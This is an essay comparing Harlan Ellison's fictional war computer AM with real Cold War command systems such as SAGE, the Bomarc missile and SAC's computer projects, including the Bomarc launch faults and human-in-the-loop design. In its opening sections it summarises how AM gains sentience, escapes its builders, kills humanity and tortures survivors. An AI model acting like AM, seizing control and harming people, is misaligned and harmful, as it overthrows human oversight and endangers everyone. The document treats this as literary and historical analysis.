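# Cold War Automated Command and Control and the War Supercomputer AM

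## What the story says about AM, and what command and control means

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union linked radars, computers, bombers and missiles into networks that would warn their leaders of an attack and carry orders to their forces. From the 1950s, engineers gave computers a growing share of this work, and fiction writers began to imagine what would happen if computers did all of it. One example is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". AM began as a computer for fighting a third world war, but it went on to kill everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

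Ellison's story first ran in the March 1967 issue of the American science fiction magazine *IF*, for which the editor, Frederik Pohl, had brought together several winners of the Hugo, the field's best-known award. The story won its own Hugo in 1968, according to the Encyclopedia.com study guide *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. Pohl toned down the sexual passages, and later printings restored them. Odom's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, the official guide to a 1995 computer game based on the story, reprints the fuller text. The two versions give AM's history in almost the same words.

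When the story opens, the five prisoners have spent 109 years inside the machine's underground caverns. AM does not let them age or die. It starves them and lets them march for months towards canned food, which they then find they cannot open. Ted, who narrates the story, and Ellen, the only woman, then kill the other three with spears of ice, and Ted kills Ellen. AM turns him into a mouthless lump of jelly so that he cannot kill himself.

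### How Gorrister tells it

AM's origin takes up a few lines of dialogue. A prisoner named Gorrister recites it by a campfire to Benny, whom AM has driven mad and has just blinded. Gorrister has told it a thousand times, a little more briefly each time, and Ted, the narrator, remarks that there is nothing to tell beyond the bare facts. The only full account of AM's beginnings is therefore something like a bedtime story, a century old, and it reaches the reader through Ted. Ellison said in a March 1995 interview, which Odom printed, that AM has made Ted paranoid and that Ted's reports are unreliable.

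Gorrister begins with the name. The letters first stood for Allied Mastercomputer, then for Adaptive Manipulator. Later the machine "developed sentience and linked itself up", and people called it an Aggressive Menace, "but by then it was too late". Finally it called itself AM, as in "I think, therefore I am". The first two names describe equipment and its function, while the third expresses people's fear. The third name also implies that for some time, however short, people knew the machine was dangerous and could not stop it, though Gorrister does not mention anyone trying.

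Gorrister tells Benny that the Cold War became World War Three and kept going, until it was "a very complex war, so they needed the computers to handle it". The builders sank shafts and made a Chinese AM, a Russian AM and a Yankee AM. They kept adding elements, and everything was fine until they had honeycombed the whole planet. Then "AM woke up and knew who he was, and he linked himself". He began "feeding all the killing data" until everyone was dead except five people.

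Gorrister's account contains little military detail. He mentions no missile, bomb or nuclear weapon, and he does not explain what the killing data were or where AM fed them. The Encyclopedia.com guide interprets the story as a cautionary tale about nuclear proliferation, which is fair given the date and the three countries, but readers supply the nuclear war themselves. In the game guide, Odom filled this gap by having AM fire every missile and biological weapon within its reach.

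### One machine or three

Gorrister never identifies the American computer as the one that woke. He gives the American, Russian and Chinese machines the same name, and when he describes the waking he stops mentioning nationalities and speaks of a single AM that linked *himself*. This could equally mean that one machine seized the other two or that three parts of one mind joined up. Ellison left the question open in 1967, and the wording is the same in IF and in the reprint. Many summaries, however, have the American computer waking first and absorbing the other two. The Bedlam Files' *I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream*, an essay on the story and its adaptations, comes close to this, describing an AM that grows sentient and eventually "assimilates the world's other major supercomputers".

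In 1995 he gave a more definite but different account. He told an interviewer, the television writer J. Michael Straczynski, that the Americans sank the Allied Mastercomputer in the Rocky Mountains, the Russians put theirs in the Urals and the Chinese built a third. Their makers programmed the machines to repair themselves and to keep up with the intelligence of their rivals, so each one grew until together they filled the centre of the Earth. At that point, he said, "they linked and the three of them gained sentience." In this version no machine conquers another, and they link before gaining sentience, the reverse of Gorrister's order. The game's publisher, Cyberdreams, gave the same account in its foreword to the guide, which describes a "deadly trio" of self-repairing machines that united.

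The absorption version probably came from the name. In the interview, Ellison used "Allied Mastercomputer" only for the American machine. Odom, in the guide's opening chapter, also starts with the Defense Department, which digs shafts with money from the House of Representatives, and then adds that China and Russia built their own versions. Anyone who assumes AM was American from the start will naturally read "he linked himself" as a takeover. This is an inference, since none of the summaries includes an explanation for its version.

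The 1995 material also changes the order of events, which matters more for a comparison with real systems. Cyberdreams wrote that AM, once united, *started* the Final War, and Odom has scientists building the machine in case of another world war. In the story, people had already been fighting the war for some time when they decided that they could no longer run it themselves.

### What Ellison said about his sources

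The story's title came from a drawing. In a 2008 interview, The A.V. Club's *Harlan Ellison, Part Two*, Ellison said that his friend William Rotsler, a writer and artist, had sketched a little creature like a rag doll, with stitches where its mouth should have been, and had given it the line "I have no mouth, and I must scream". Ellison asked to use the line, and Rotsler agreed. The Bedlam Files adds a second visual source, a pair of illustrations by the Californian artist Dennis Smith, and the magazine printing does carry the credit "Illustrated by SMITH". Both sources relate to the mouthless thing that Ted becomes, not to a war computer.

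Ellison spoke about the computer only in general terms. The Bedlam Files quotes him as insisting that the story opposes "misuse by humans", not technology. The essay gives no source for the remark, but it fits what he told Straczynski in 1995, that nothing is inherently bad about machines and the danger lies in what people do with science. By his account, AM is demented because its programmers' flaws have come out in it.

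Ellison did not name any real military system in these statements, including SAGE, the American air defence network that linked radars to large computers from 1958. He mentioned the Rocky Mountains only in passing, almost thirty years after the story, and did not connect them with Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which they bring to mind. The joint American and Canadian air defence command opened an underground operations centre there in 1966, and the Cyberdreams foreword says Ellison wrote the story that same year. Any claim that he modelled AM on a particular machine is a guess. The real systems provide context by showing what a reader in 1967 might have had reason to believe about computers and war.

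### Command and control

*Command and control* is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment that a commander uses to learn what is happening and direct forces. It includes satellites and runners carrying notes between trenches, but not weapons. An army with plenty of guns can still lose because its general is wrong about where the enemy is, or because the order to move arrives too late.

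Nuclear weapons made command and control more important because governments meant to use them for *deterrence*, which is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a response so damaging that the attack would not be worth making. Planners most feared a *first strike*, in which one side opens a nuclear war by trying to destroy the other's bombers, missiles and headquarters before it can use them. *Retaliation* is the response by whatever forces survive such a strike. For the threat of retaliation to deter anyone, some weapons have to survive, along with a person who has the authority to order their use and a line of communication from that person to the crews.

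The command system therefore became a target itself. It had to work during an attack, even with headquarters burning and telephone lines cut, and it had to do nothing in peacetime when a radar fault or a misread signal looked like an attack. Measures that help with the first requirement, such as spreading authority more widely or shortening the procedure, tend to make the second harder to meet.

### From hours to minutes

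Time pressure made both demands harder to meet. In the early 1950s, the danger to American cities came from bombers. A jet bomber cruising at 800 kilometres an hour needs ten hours to cover 8,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Soviet territory to the American interior, and radars in the far north could detect it hours before it arrived. Officers had time to send up fighters to look at it, telephone one another, wake the president, and change their minds.

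In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which covers the same distance in about half an hour. Radar cannot detect such a missile until it has climbed above the horizon, so the early-warning stations that the United States brought into service from 1960 were expected to give about fifteen minutes' warning. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could leave less time. If officers take five minutes to conclude that the attack is real, and an order takes another five to reach the crews and be carried out, a fifteen-minute warning leaves the president five minutes to decide.

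Computers are usually put into nuclear command because people are too slow, but in Ellison's story the reason is complexity. Gorrister says the war had too much going on for anyone to keep track of, and he never mentions warning time. Ellison gave the same explanation in 1995. The two pressures often occur together, since an air defence commander may face hundreds of aircraft and have only minutes to deal with them, but they call for different machines. Shortage of time favours a device that reacts, while complexity favours one that keeps a picture of the whole war and moves forces around in it, which needs far more information.

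### The four steps, and AM's share of them

Comparing AM with real systems is easier if we divide command into four steps: *detecting*, *assessing*, *deciding* and *executing*. We can then ask whether a person or a machine does each one.

| Step | When an unknown aircraft approaches | What Gorrister tells of AM |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A radar picks up an echo and fixes its position | Nothing: he mentions no sensors and no warning |
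| Assessing | Someone, or some program, works out whether it is a bomber, an airliner or a fault | Only a hint: the war had grown too complex, so people needed computers |
| Deciding | A commander chooses to attack, to wait or to ignore it | Nothing about the years before the waking; afterwards AM alone |
| Executing | Fighters take off, or a crew fires a missile | AM feeds "the killing data" until everyone is dead |

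In a *semi-automatic* system, a machine does some of these steps and people do the rest. Engineers were using the word long before Ellison wrote the story, and the first two letters of SAGE stand for it. *Human in the loop* is a narrower term, meaning that force is used only after a person decides to use it, so it concerns only the third step, the decision. A network could detect, assess and execute by machine and still have a human in the loop if a person made the decision. That does not guarantee a well-informed decision, because someone with five minutes and one screen knows only what the machine displays.

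A machine also does not need intelligence to operate without people. A landmine explodes when it detects a weight. It makes no real assessment, and no one decides anything when it kills. The person who laid it made the decision, perhaps years earlier, without knowing who would set it off.

It is unclear how much control humans had over AM before it woke. "Handle it" could describe a machine that kept the maps and supply tables while generals gave the orders, or one that had been running the war for years with nobody checking. Its second name, Adaptive Manipulator, is weak evidence for the latter, since it suggests a machine that adjusts its own methods and acts on the world. Gorrister's "everything was fine" suggests only that the machines had so far done what their builders wanted. After waking, AM clearly chooses its own purpose and carries it out, and no human has any part in the decision.

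Deterrence had already failed when the builders sank AM's first shafts, and AM was not retaliating for any attack when it eventually killed. This separates it from the doomsday machine, a device imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a set line. Such a device has a single response to a single event. The three governments in Ellison's story wanted help running a war in progress, day after day, and SAGE was the closest match for that job among the computers that existed in 1967.

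## The SAGE air defence network and what its operators decided

SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, divided the United States and part of Canada into sectors, each with a computer that tracked the aircraft over it. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed it in the 1950s to defend against a mass raid by Soviet bombers. Until then, American air defence had relied on people to pass on reports and direct the fighters, much as in the Second World War. Everett, Zraket and Benington explained in *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, a paper for visitors to SAGE sites, that those methods could no longer cope with the growing threat. Gorrister says AM was built for a similar reason, because the war had become too complex for people to run.

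Each sector had a *direction centre*, a windowless concrete building with an IBM computer, the AN/FSQ-7, on the second floor and the operators on the fourth. Over a hundred officers and airmen worked there, most of them at consoles connected to the computer.

### From radar echo to interception

If a bomber had approached Boston from the Atlantic in about 1960, a radar on a patrol ship or aircraft might have detected it first. The crew would have reported it by voice or teletype, and an operator ashore would have punched the report on to cards for the computer. Once the bomber came within range of a coastal search radar, equipment at the radar site would have detected it automatically, turned each echo into a digital message and sent it over a telephone line, at 1,300 pulses per second, to the Boston sector's direction centre at Stewart Air Force Base in New York State.

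Operators had some control over what the computer detected. Radars also pick up hills and buildings, and the smaller radars that filled gaps in the coverage sent their echoes to a screen where each one appeared as a blue flash followed by a yellow glow. A light sensor above the screen passed the blue flashes to the computer. According to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), an operator painted over unwanted echoes with a liquid that blocked blue light. The operator could still see the yellow glow through the paint, but the computer received nothing from that patch. Presumably the computer would also have missed a bomber flying across the patch, unless another radar covered the same spot.

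The computer converted the reports from different radars to positions on a single map. It joined successive echoes into a *track*, which gave an aircraft's position, speed and heading. It drew the tracks on 19-inch screens, which operators watched, and updated the picture every two and a half seconds. When an aircraft crossed into the next sector, the computer sent its track to the neighbouring centre.

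Machines and people next worked out whose aircraft it was. Some aircraft carried equipment that identified them automatically. Airlines and military units also had to file flight plans, which the computer continually compared with the radar tracks. It counted how often an aircraft strayed from its course and alerted an operator each time. A track that matched nothing went to the identification room, where a person judged whether it was hostile. Everett and colleagues thought people had to make "tactical judgments such as aircraft identification or weapons deployment and commitment".

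*Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public talk by two SAGE engineers and a historian, began with an Air Force film that shows how officers responded to an alarm in the weapons room. Two senior officers assess the threat and hand the track to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters and gives control of the interception to an intercept director. The computer helped by showing which weapons were available and where they could meet the bomber. To match a fighter with a bomber, an officer pointed a *light gun*, a light sensor with a pistol grip and a trigger, at the screen. *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (Earnest, 1989) compared using it to playing an arcade game.

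Les Earnest worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960, at first at MIT. When someone in the 1998 audience asked whether SAGE could launch a weapon without human intervention, he said no, because it always took two levels of people, one to designate the target and another to launch. The historian Paul Edwards added that the designers had considered automatic launching.

After the decision, machines again did most of the work. If the weapons director had chosen fighters, the computer worked out their course and sent steering instructions by radio to a display in each cockpit. The pilot flew the aircraft, found the bomber on the fighter's own radar and fired. The first programs did not account for the room a jet needs to turn. In Ed Thelen's *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of veterans' recollections, one pilot remembered overshooting his turns by as much as six to eight miles. The computer would then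 send a correction, and he would overshoot that too. With better programs and a new radio link, the system worked so well that pilots and controllers hardly needed to speak.

The weapons director could instead choose a Bomarc, a missile made by Boeing. The roof of its shelter opened within five seconds of the launch command, and a hydraulic arm raised the missile upright. A rocket lifted it off and ramjet engines carried it towards the bomber. The computer steered it by radio until the missile's own radar found the target. The first model had a range of about 125 miles (200 kilometres). According to Air Defense Command's official history, *Interceptor Missiles in Air Defense 1944-1964*, the Air Force first planned to give Bomarc a conventional warhead, and later wanted a choice of conventional and nuclear ones. It settled on nuclear warheads alone in November 1956, after engineers had struggled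 to make the missile accurate enough for conventional explosives.

The Bomarc was an unmanned missile, so it had no pilot to question a foolish instruction. SAGE had a return-to-base command for fighters, and the pilot in Thelen's collection recalled that someone tried it on a simulated Bomarc during an exercise. The simulated missile turned round and headed back to base. The Air Force disabled the command for the nuclear-armed version.

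SAGE therefore had a human in the loop, since people decided whether to attack, but they relied on the machine for nearly all their information. One veteran told Thelen that when too much data came in, the program took longer and longer to complete each cycle, and at fifteen seconds the centre began to dump data. Operators avoided this by choosing in advance which data to let in. *SAGE System*, a technical description of the software, says that the program "controls the complex decision making process" of air defence, but its next sentence makes a smaller claim, that military units used the program to carry out the commands that came from those decisions.

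The weapons also limited what the computer could do. A faulty or hostile AN/FSQ-7 might have hidden a raid or sent fighters the wrong way, but every weapon it directed was designed to shoot down aircraft near North America. None could have reached the Soviet Union, let alone killed everyone on Earth.

### The size of the network and its cost

The AN/FSQ-7 contained almost 60,000 vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors, and carried out about 75,000 instructions per second. It consisted of two identical computers. One ran the air defence while the other stood by with a recent copy of the data, ready to take over within seconds if the first failed. Edwards put its total downtime at between one and ten hours a year, when most other computers were down for weeks.

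Descriptions of the computer's memory differ because IBM enlarged it. Everett and colleagues described 8,192 words of 32 bits each, which is 32 kilobytes. Earnest remembered 256 kilobytes, or 65,536 words, and the programmer James Wong put the final size at 69,000 words, including a small unit that IBM added later. None of these could hold a single photograph from a modern phone. Earnest also recalled about 50 display consoles at each site, with two people per console, which agrees with the hundred or so operators that Everett and colleagues described.

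The Air Force built fewer centres than it had planned. In December 1955 it intended to open 46 direction centres by 1961, according to *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a history of air defence and nuclear command. It reduced the number to 32 in 1956 and 28 in 1957, and added eight *combat centres*, each to supervise several sectors. It eventually built 22 direction centres, three of them with a combat centre attached.

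Other counts are slightly higher. MITRE, the company that MIT set up in 1958 to continue the engineering, counts 24 direction centres in *The SAGE Story*, and the Computer History Museum counts 23 sites in *A SAGE Defense*. Thelen's collection includes a list of 22, all in the United States, and adding the Canadian centre at North Bay, Ontario, gives the museum's 23. Volmar includes North Bay in his 22 but leaves out an unfinished centre near San Francisco, which the Air Force brought into use in 1966 with a newer computer. This omission may explain why his count is one lower than the museum's.

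The Air Force had already closed five SAGE centres by 1963, when the last one opened at North Bay, and none of the five had run for more than four years. It closed four more in 1966 and 1967 and eight in 1968 and 1969, and kept the last six running until 1983. The Air Force was therefore switching off its war computers when *IF* published Ellison's story in March 1967, while the governments in the story keep adding to theirs. The Air Force had also abandoned a plan for new centres hundreds of feet underground, with transistor computers, in 1959, when digging had begun only at North Bay.

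The ballistic missile was the main reason for the retreat. The Soviet Union had invested in missiles and built few long-range bombers, so SAGE had little to intercept. It could not stop missiles, and its buildings were easy targets for them.

Estimates of SAGE's cost run from about 1 billion dollars to 12 billion, largely because they measure different things. The December 1955 plan budgeted 1.161 billion to build the 46 centres. According to Volmar, the programme was costing 2 billion a year by 1962, and he also cites an estimate of 11 billion for the whole project. Edwards called the total hard to calculate and put it between 4 and 12 billion in roughly 1960 dollars.

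The range probably also reflects whether the estimates include the radars and weapons. In October 1957 the Air Force expected to spend almost 4 billion dollars on the Bomarc missile alone by 1962. MITRE's comparison, that SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, fits any figure in Edwards's range, since the Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion wartime dollars, or a little over 3 billion in 1960 money.

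### The Bomarc launch faults

The officers at the consoles controlled the missiles only if every launch command came from them. Earnest's group, whose job was to connect Bomarc to SAGE, found two faults that could have produced launch commands without any action by the officers.

The first involved a test switch. With the switch set to "test", a crew could send artificial launch commands to check the missiles' electronics, while the equipment stopped the missiles from rising and firing. But each missile stayed ready for launch after its test. If someone then turned the switch back to "operate" without resetting the missiles one by one, every tested missile would immediately have stood up and launched. According to Boeing's *IM-99A Bases*, a handbook to the first Bomarc sites, the one at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey had 56 missile shelters, so this mistake could, in principle, have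 launched dozens of missiles. One of the engineers noticed the problem while reviewing the design, and Boeing soon corrected it.

Earnest found the second fault while seeking permission to put nuclear warheads on Bomarc. He had to convince a government board that equipment failure was extremely unlikely to launch a missile on any given day, and that one berserk person could not launch one alone. The commands travelled from the direction centre over two telephone lines, which followed different routes so that a single bomb or breakdown was less likely to cut both. When the first line failed, a box at the missile site switched to the second and stayed connected to it even if it was dead too. In that case, the amplifiers boosted the noise on the line, and the receiver read it as random bits.

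Random bits will eventually produce any command. One of Earnest's colleagues calculated that they would produce a "fire" command to one of the missiles in a little over two minutes on average. The calculation used a Markov analysis, a method for calculating how a system moves by chance from one state to another.

By a rough calculation, such a command would have been about 17 bits long. A particular pattern of n bits has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of occurring at any given point in a random stream, so it takes about 2ⁿ bits to appear. (Patterns that can overlap with themselves, such as a row of ones, take somewhat longer.) Two minutes of noise at 1,300 bits per second contains 156,000 bits, which is closest to 2¹⁷, or 131,072.

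This is only an illustration. The speed of 1,300 comes from Everett and colleagues, who gave it for SAGE's fast digital lines in general and mentioned radar sites and neighbouring centres as typical uses. They did not give a speed for the lines to the missiles, and when asked in 1998, Earnest could not remember how fast the land lines were. The result also assumes that only one pattern would raise a missile. If each of 56 missiles had its own address, noise that matched any of the 56 commands would have raised one, and commands would need about 23 bits to give the same two minutes.

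The false command would not have launched the missile, because "fire" was only the first of several commands it needed. The missile also had to receive its direction, speed and altitude within a limited time, or the equipment would cancel the launch. Earnest's group showed that noise was extremely unlikely to produce a complete and acceptable set before time ran out. Longer messages take far longer to appear by chance. On the same assumptions as before, a particular pattern of 34 bits, twice as long, would take about five months to appear, and one of 51 bits about 55,000 years. The test-switch fault was more dangerous in this respect, presumably because the test signals had already supplied everything the missile needed.

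Earnest wrote a report on the problem titled "Inadvertent erection of the IM-99A", using the missile's official name. He recalled that about two weeks after it came out, both lines failed at a Bomarc site in Maryland, near Washington. A missile rose upright, began its launch sequence and then stopped, which terrified the crew. The Air Force put him in charge of a committee to fix the fault. The simple fix was to make the box disconnect when both lines were bad. This made the link *fail-safe*, meaning that a fault or a loss of contact would not lead to an attack.

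All of this comes from Earnest, who first published it about thirty years after the events and told both stories again in 1998 with hardly any changes. Boeing's handbook confirms that the launch equipment would automatically return a missile to safe storage after a malfunction. The Maryland location is more doubtful. The handbook lists five bases for this model, in New Jersey, New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Virginia, and none of the 40 sites that Air Defense Command planned in 1956 was in Maryland. Earnest may have misremembered the state, but his explanation of the fault does not depend on it.

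Neither fault involved a computer making a decision. Both levels of human approval were in the direction centre, so they could not have stopped the false commands, which would have arisen later, at the missile site or on the telephone line.

### Whether SAGE would have stopped a raid

Earnest thought SAGE would have been nearly useless in a war, mainly because of jamming. A bomber could transmit radio noise to hide its distance from the radar and blur its direction, or release decoys to create false echoes. Either would make the tracking programs fail. In his first week at MIT, he asked a radar specialist what they did if the enemy jammed them. "Well, we shut down," the man replied. Engineers later added some countermeasures, but Earnest considered them patches and thought a much simpler system would have done better.

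Exercises did not settle the matter, partly because some were too easy. Gary Odle, who directed fighters from the centre at Duluth, Minnesota, in the 1970s, told Thelen that the American bombers playing the enemy always came in high and slow, through the middle of the radar coverage. The defenders scored about 99 per cent. Joe Romito, who had served in an Army missile brigade in San Francisco, described exercises of the same name in the late 1960s, in which the bombers jammed as hard as they could and the Army's Nike missiles stopped a third of them at best. The two men were writing about different weapons and years, but the gap suggests that the score depended heavily on how hard the attackers tried.

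Bomarc's test results were mixed. In 1956 it intercepted a slow propeller-driven drone in three of six attempts, and in a series that began in July 1957, three of nine missiles completed their missions. According to Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Missiles 1962-1963*, one of three test launches of the first model in 1962 succeeded, scoring a direct hit on a supersonic drone 120 miles away.

The buildings were another weakness. Earnest wrote that MIT had wanted the centres underground and far from other targets, but the Pentagon chose concrete buildings above ground to save money. He also claimed that Air Defense Command put many of them on the bases of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, because those bases had the best officers' clubs. The Soviet Union would have attacked the bomber bases first and destroyed the SAGE centres along with them.

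Frank Mertely, who helped plan SAGE's installation in 1954, disputed the claim about the clubs. He told Thelen that the planners' first priority was avoiding major targets, and that some sites became targets only years later, when Strategic Air Command spread its aircraft over more bases. His account of the motive is probably better, since he was there when the planning began. He agreed, however, that the centres ended up more vulnerable.

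Edwards also concluded that SAGE probably would not have worked, and said the Air Force had fudged many of its tests. Even a good air defence would have had to meet an almost impossible standard. In the Battle of Britain, he said, the defenders shot down about 10 per cent of the attacking aircraft, which was among the best rates on record and enough to win. But in a nuclear war, half a dozen bombers getting through would be a catastrophe. If 200 bombers had attacked and SAGE had stopped 95 per cent, ten would still have reached their targets.

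SAGE's defenders usually point to what the project did for computing. Its engineers developed magnetic-core memory, sent digital data over telephone lines and connected computers in different cities. The project employed 800 programmers at its peak, by some estimates a fifth of the world's total, and many went on to found companies. IBM drew on the work for SABRE, the airline booking system. Wong recalled a saying in the industry that "it was first done in SAGE". The critics accept most of this. Edwards listed many of the inventions, and Earnest called SAGE a marvellous technological solution to the wrong problem.

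Volmar objects to judging SAGE by these benefits, because the Air Force did not fund it to create a computer industry and nobody in 1950 could have predicted the results. He also notes that the best-known history of the project, by Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith, grew out of work for the Air Force and MITRE, and that later historians adopted much of its account. He thinks the Air Force never set a standard for judging whether SAGE succeeded or failed. Earnest, who worked on SAGE, similarly said that the system was never required to defeat any particular kind of bomber attack.

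Volmar explains how this could happen using the "garbage-can model" from the sociology of organisations, in which solutions and problems arise separately and are matched partly by chance. The history of SAGE's computer fits the model well. The machine grew out of Whirlwind, which MIT began in 1944 as a flight simulator for the Navy. By 1949 the Navy was losing patience with the expense, and the project's leader, Jay Forrester, was looking for other sponsors and uses. Then the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the Air Force needed to show that it was doing something about air defence.

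The better evidence supports the critics who doubted that SAGE could have stopped a determined raid, and the people who praise its technology mostly do not try to answer them. Earnest allowed that SAGE might have helped to deter an attack, since no bombers ever came. That is hard to test, because the Soviet Union had other reasons to prefer missiles, including the cost of long-range bombers and its lack of bases near the United States.

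Despite these doubts, other parts of the armed forces wanted something similar. Generals and members of Congress toured the direction centres, and Earnest wrote that the dim rooms full of glowing blue screens looked to them like the right kind of place to run a war. Film studios liked the look too, and by 1966 they were using parts of scrapped AN/FSQ-7s as scenery. Strategic Air Command soon had its own computer system, and Edwards counted about 25 other computerised command systems under construction in the late 1950s and the 1960s. According to Earnest, their specifications generally contained no measures of performance either. The armed forces assumed that computers would do the existing work faster and better.

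## American, Soviet and Chinese war computers, and whether they could have merged

Gorrister tells Benny that each of the three powers built its own AM. In March 1967, when *IF* published the story, the United States had finished or was building dozens of computerised command systems. The Soviet Union had fast computers for shooting down missiles and simpler equipment for guiding fighters. China had a handful of general-purpose machines, which scientists used for calculation. None of these computers ran a war, and none was connected to another power's computers.

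### American systems after SAGE

The Air Force gave each new command project a three-digit number followed by the letter L, and engineers called the projects *L-systems*. Earnest, who advised on one of them after leaving SAGE, wrote that the colonels in charge were under pressure to spend each year's money before the year ended. He said they never discussed at their monthly reviews how well the equipment would work in use.

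Strategic Air Command's own project was 465L. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), an official history that the government released in 1992, traces it to a problem much like the one in Ellison's story. By 1954 so many reports were reaching the command's underground control centre in Nebraska that its commander doubted the staff could keep track of the bombers. In May 1957 the command began running an IBM 704 computer alongside the manual system. The computer could do the work, but people still passed on and posted much of the information by hand. The centre's picture of the force was six hours out of date at worst and an hour and a half on average, three times as long as a Soviet missile would have taken to cross the Arctic.

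Strategic Air Command asked for a replacement that would link computers at several headquarters. The estimated cost rose from 107 million dollars in 1958 to 388 million in 1960, and more than six years passed before the system worked even in part. Officials in the office of the Secretary of Defense asked why they should pay for a system that Soviet missiles would probably destroy before anyone could use it. The command answered that the system would be worth the money for peacetime training alone.

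In July 1961 the Defense Department limited 465L to tasks before an attack. To command its forces afterwards, Strategic Air Command relied mainly on Looking Glass, a converted tanker aircraft carrying a general and a staff of nine. Looking Glass was the part of the system most likely to survive a nuclear strike, and one such aircraft had been in the air at all times since February. Planners hoped to put computers on board, but engineers could not make suitable ones small enough, and a budget cut reduced research funding from $20 million to $1 million, so the staff relied on radios instead.

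Strategic Air Command also planned something closer to AM, a computer centre 3,500 feet (about 1,070 metres) underground. It was to process data for the airborne staff after an attack, house some 200 people in isolation for a month, and withstand a direct hit from a 100-megaton bomb. The cheapest site was a deep mine near Cripple Creek, Colorado, in the Rocky Mountains. Ellison later said the Americans had sunk their machine in the Rockies, but nothing suggests that he knew of the plan. The estimated cost doubled to over 200 million dollars, the Air Force doubted that the centre would survive future weapons, and the command gave up the plan in 1963.

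The intelligence database 438L got further, because IBM delivered it. It ran on an IBM 7090 computer with about thirty tape drives at Strategic Air Command's headquarters, and it was supposed to replace sergeants who read reports and kept summaries on paper and on boards. Entering and correcting the data took several days, so the database was always that far out of date. The sergeant on duty usually already knew the answers to the likely questions. Earnest wrote that after several months the staff realised nobody had queried the database. Senior officers then ordered each duty officer to query it at least twice per shift. When Earnest's group checked some months later, the total number of queries was exactly twice the number of shifts.

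Earnest claimed that none of the dozens of Air Force command projects he knew of from the early 1960s worked as well as the manual system it replaced. Gene Fucci, an engineer on the Air Force's satellite programmes, objected that the systems for controlling satellites had worked well. Earnest admitted that he knew little about those and limited his claim to the projects he knew. He was one man recalling events decades later, but the official history describes much the same troubles with 465L.

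### The worldwide network

Ellison's machines grew until they ran through the whole planet. The closest American counterpart was the World-Wide Military Command and Control System, which the Defense Department set up by directive in October 1962. It was meant to connect the command centres serving the president with those of the armed services and commanders abroad.

The president's end of this network had very little computing power. Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, dates the first computer reserved for national command to the autumn of 1962, when technicians installed an IBM 1401, a common business machine, in the Pentagon. Paul Tibbets, who had flown the plane that bombed Hiroshima, ran the command centre there and noted that it did not handle enough data to justify automation. Strategic Air Command and the air defence command had more advanced systems,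 while the other major commands had no computers for command and control.

Pearson thinks the harder problem was deciding what the computers should do. SAGE's designers knew their system had to find bombers and direct fighters to them. But nobody could specify what a president would need to know in a future crisis, so the planners could not settle which data to collect or which systems to connect. In the meantime, Pearson writes, the system was "essentially designing itself". Pearson was describing committees that added equipment without an agreed plan, though the phrase would also suit AM.

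The armed services could not easily exchange messages either. The Army, Navy and Air Force had built separate communications networks, with different frequencies, message formats and ways of putting a signal on a radio wave. Pearson compares these networks to the Tower of Babel. In some places the services ran nearly identical stations next door to each other. The Defense Department created an agency in 1960 to bring the networks together, but the services kept much of their independence. Common computers came only after Ellison's story. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), 27 command centres eventually received the same Honeywell 6000 machines, a series introduced in 1970, with common programs.

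Volmar concludes that each Air Force system seemed reasonable to the organisation that used it, but together they "failed to cohere" against the danger of nuclear war. So in 1967 there was no single American system, equivalent to the "Yankee AM", that could have merged with another.

### Lebedev's computers and the interception of March 1961

The Soviet Union built its best military computers for missile defence. Sergei Lebedev, who directed a computing institute in Moscow, designed one called the M-40 for an experimental system at Sary-Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan. The M-40 carried out about 40,000 operations per second, roughly half the speed of the computer in SAGE.

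On 4 March 1961 a crew near the Volga fired an R-12, a medium-range missile, towards the range with a dummy warhead. A long-range radar detected it, and three precision radars, set about 150 kilometres apart, measured their distances to the warhead. Each distance placed the warhead somewhere on a sphere around that radar. Two spheres meet in a circle, and a third sphere cuts that circle at two points, one of which is below ground and can be ruled out. The computer repeated this calculation as the warhead fell, predicted its path, steered an interceptor missile towards it and gave the command to explode about 25 kilometres above the ground. The interceptor's conventional charge threw out a cloud of pellets that destroyed the warhead.

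A warhead moving at three kilometres per second travels 300 metres in a tenth of a second, so no one at a console could have timed the detonation precisely enough. Of the four steps, machines did the detecting and the executing. There was almost nothing to assess, because everyone at the range knew what was coming and had already decided to shoot at it. American engineers first destroyed a long-range missile's warhead without a nuclear explosion in 1984.

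In 1967 the Soviet Union was still building a defence of this kind around Moscow. Like SAGE, it could attack only what flew into its area. A computer that took control of it could have let an American missile through, but could not have launched a missile at New York.

### Whether the Soviet Union had a SAGE

Earnest wrote that the Soviet Union never deployed a system like SAGE. He suggested that either its engineers could not build one or its leaders had the good sense not to. He had heard reports of a similar Soviet experiment, but suspected that Air Force intelligence had made them up to justify spending on SAGE.

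Soviet air defence used an automatic system called Vozdukh, which calculated courses for fighters and sent steering commands to the cockpit by radio, as SAGE did for American pilots. *Vadászrepülőgépek automatizált rávezetése VOZDUH-1M rendszerben I*, a Hungarian article by Palik on a later version, examines how much the system helped controllers direct the fighters. Because controllers directed the fighters with its help, Vozdukh was semi-automatic in the same sense as SAGE.

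The 1961 test weakens Earnest's first explanation. Tracking a falling warhead and hitting it with pellets is harder than guiding a fighter to a bomber, and Lebedev's machine did it while the Air Force was still opening SAGE centres. However, a nationwide network would have needed many such computers, and the Soviet Union produced far fewer than the United States.

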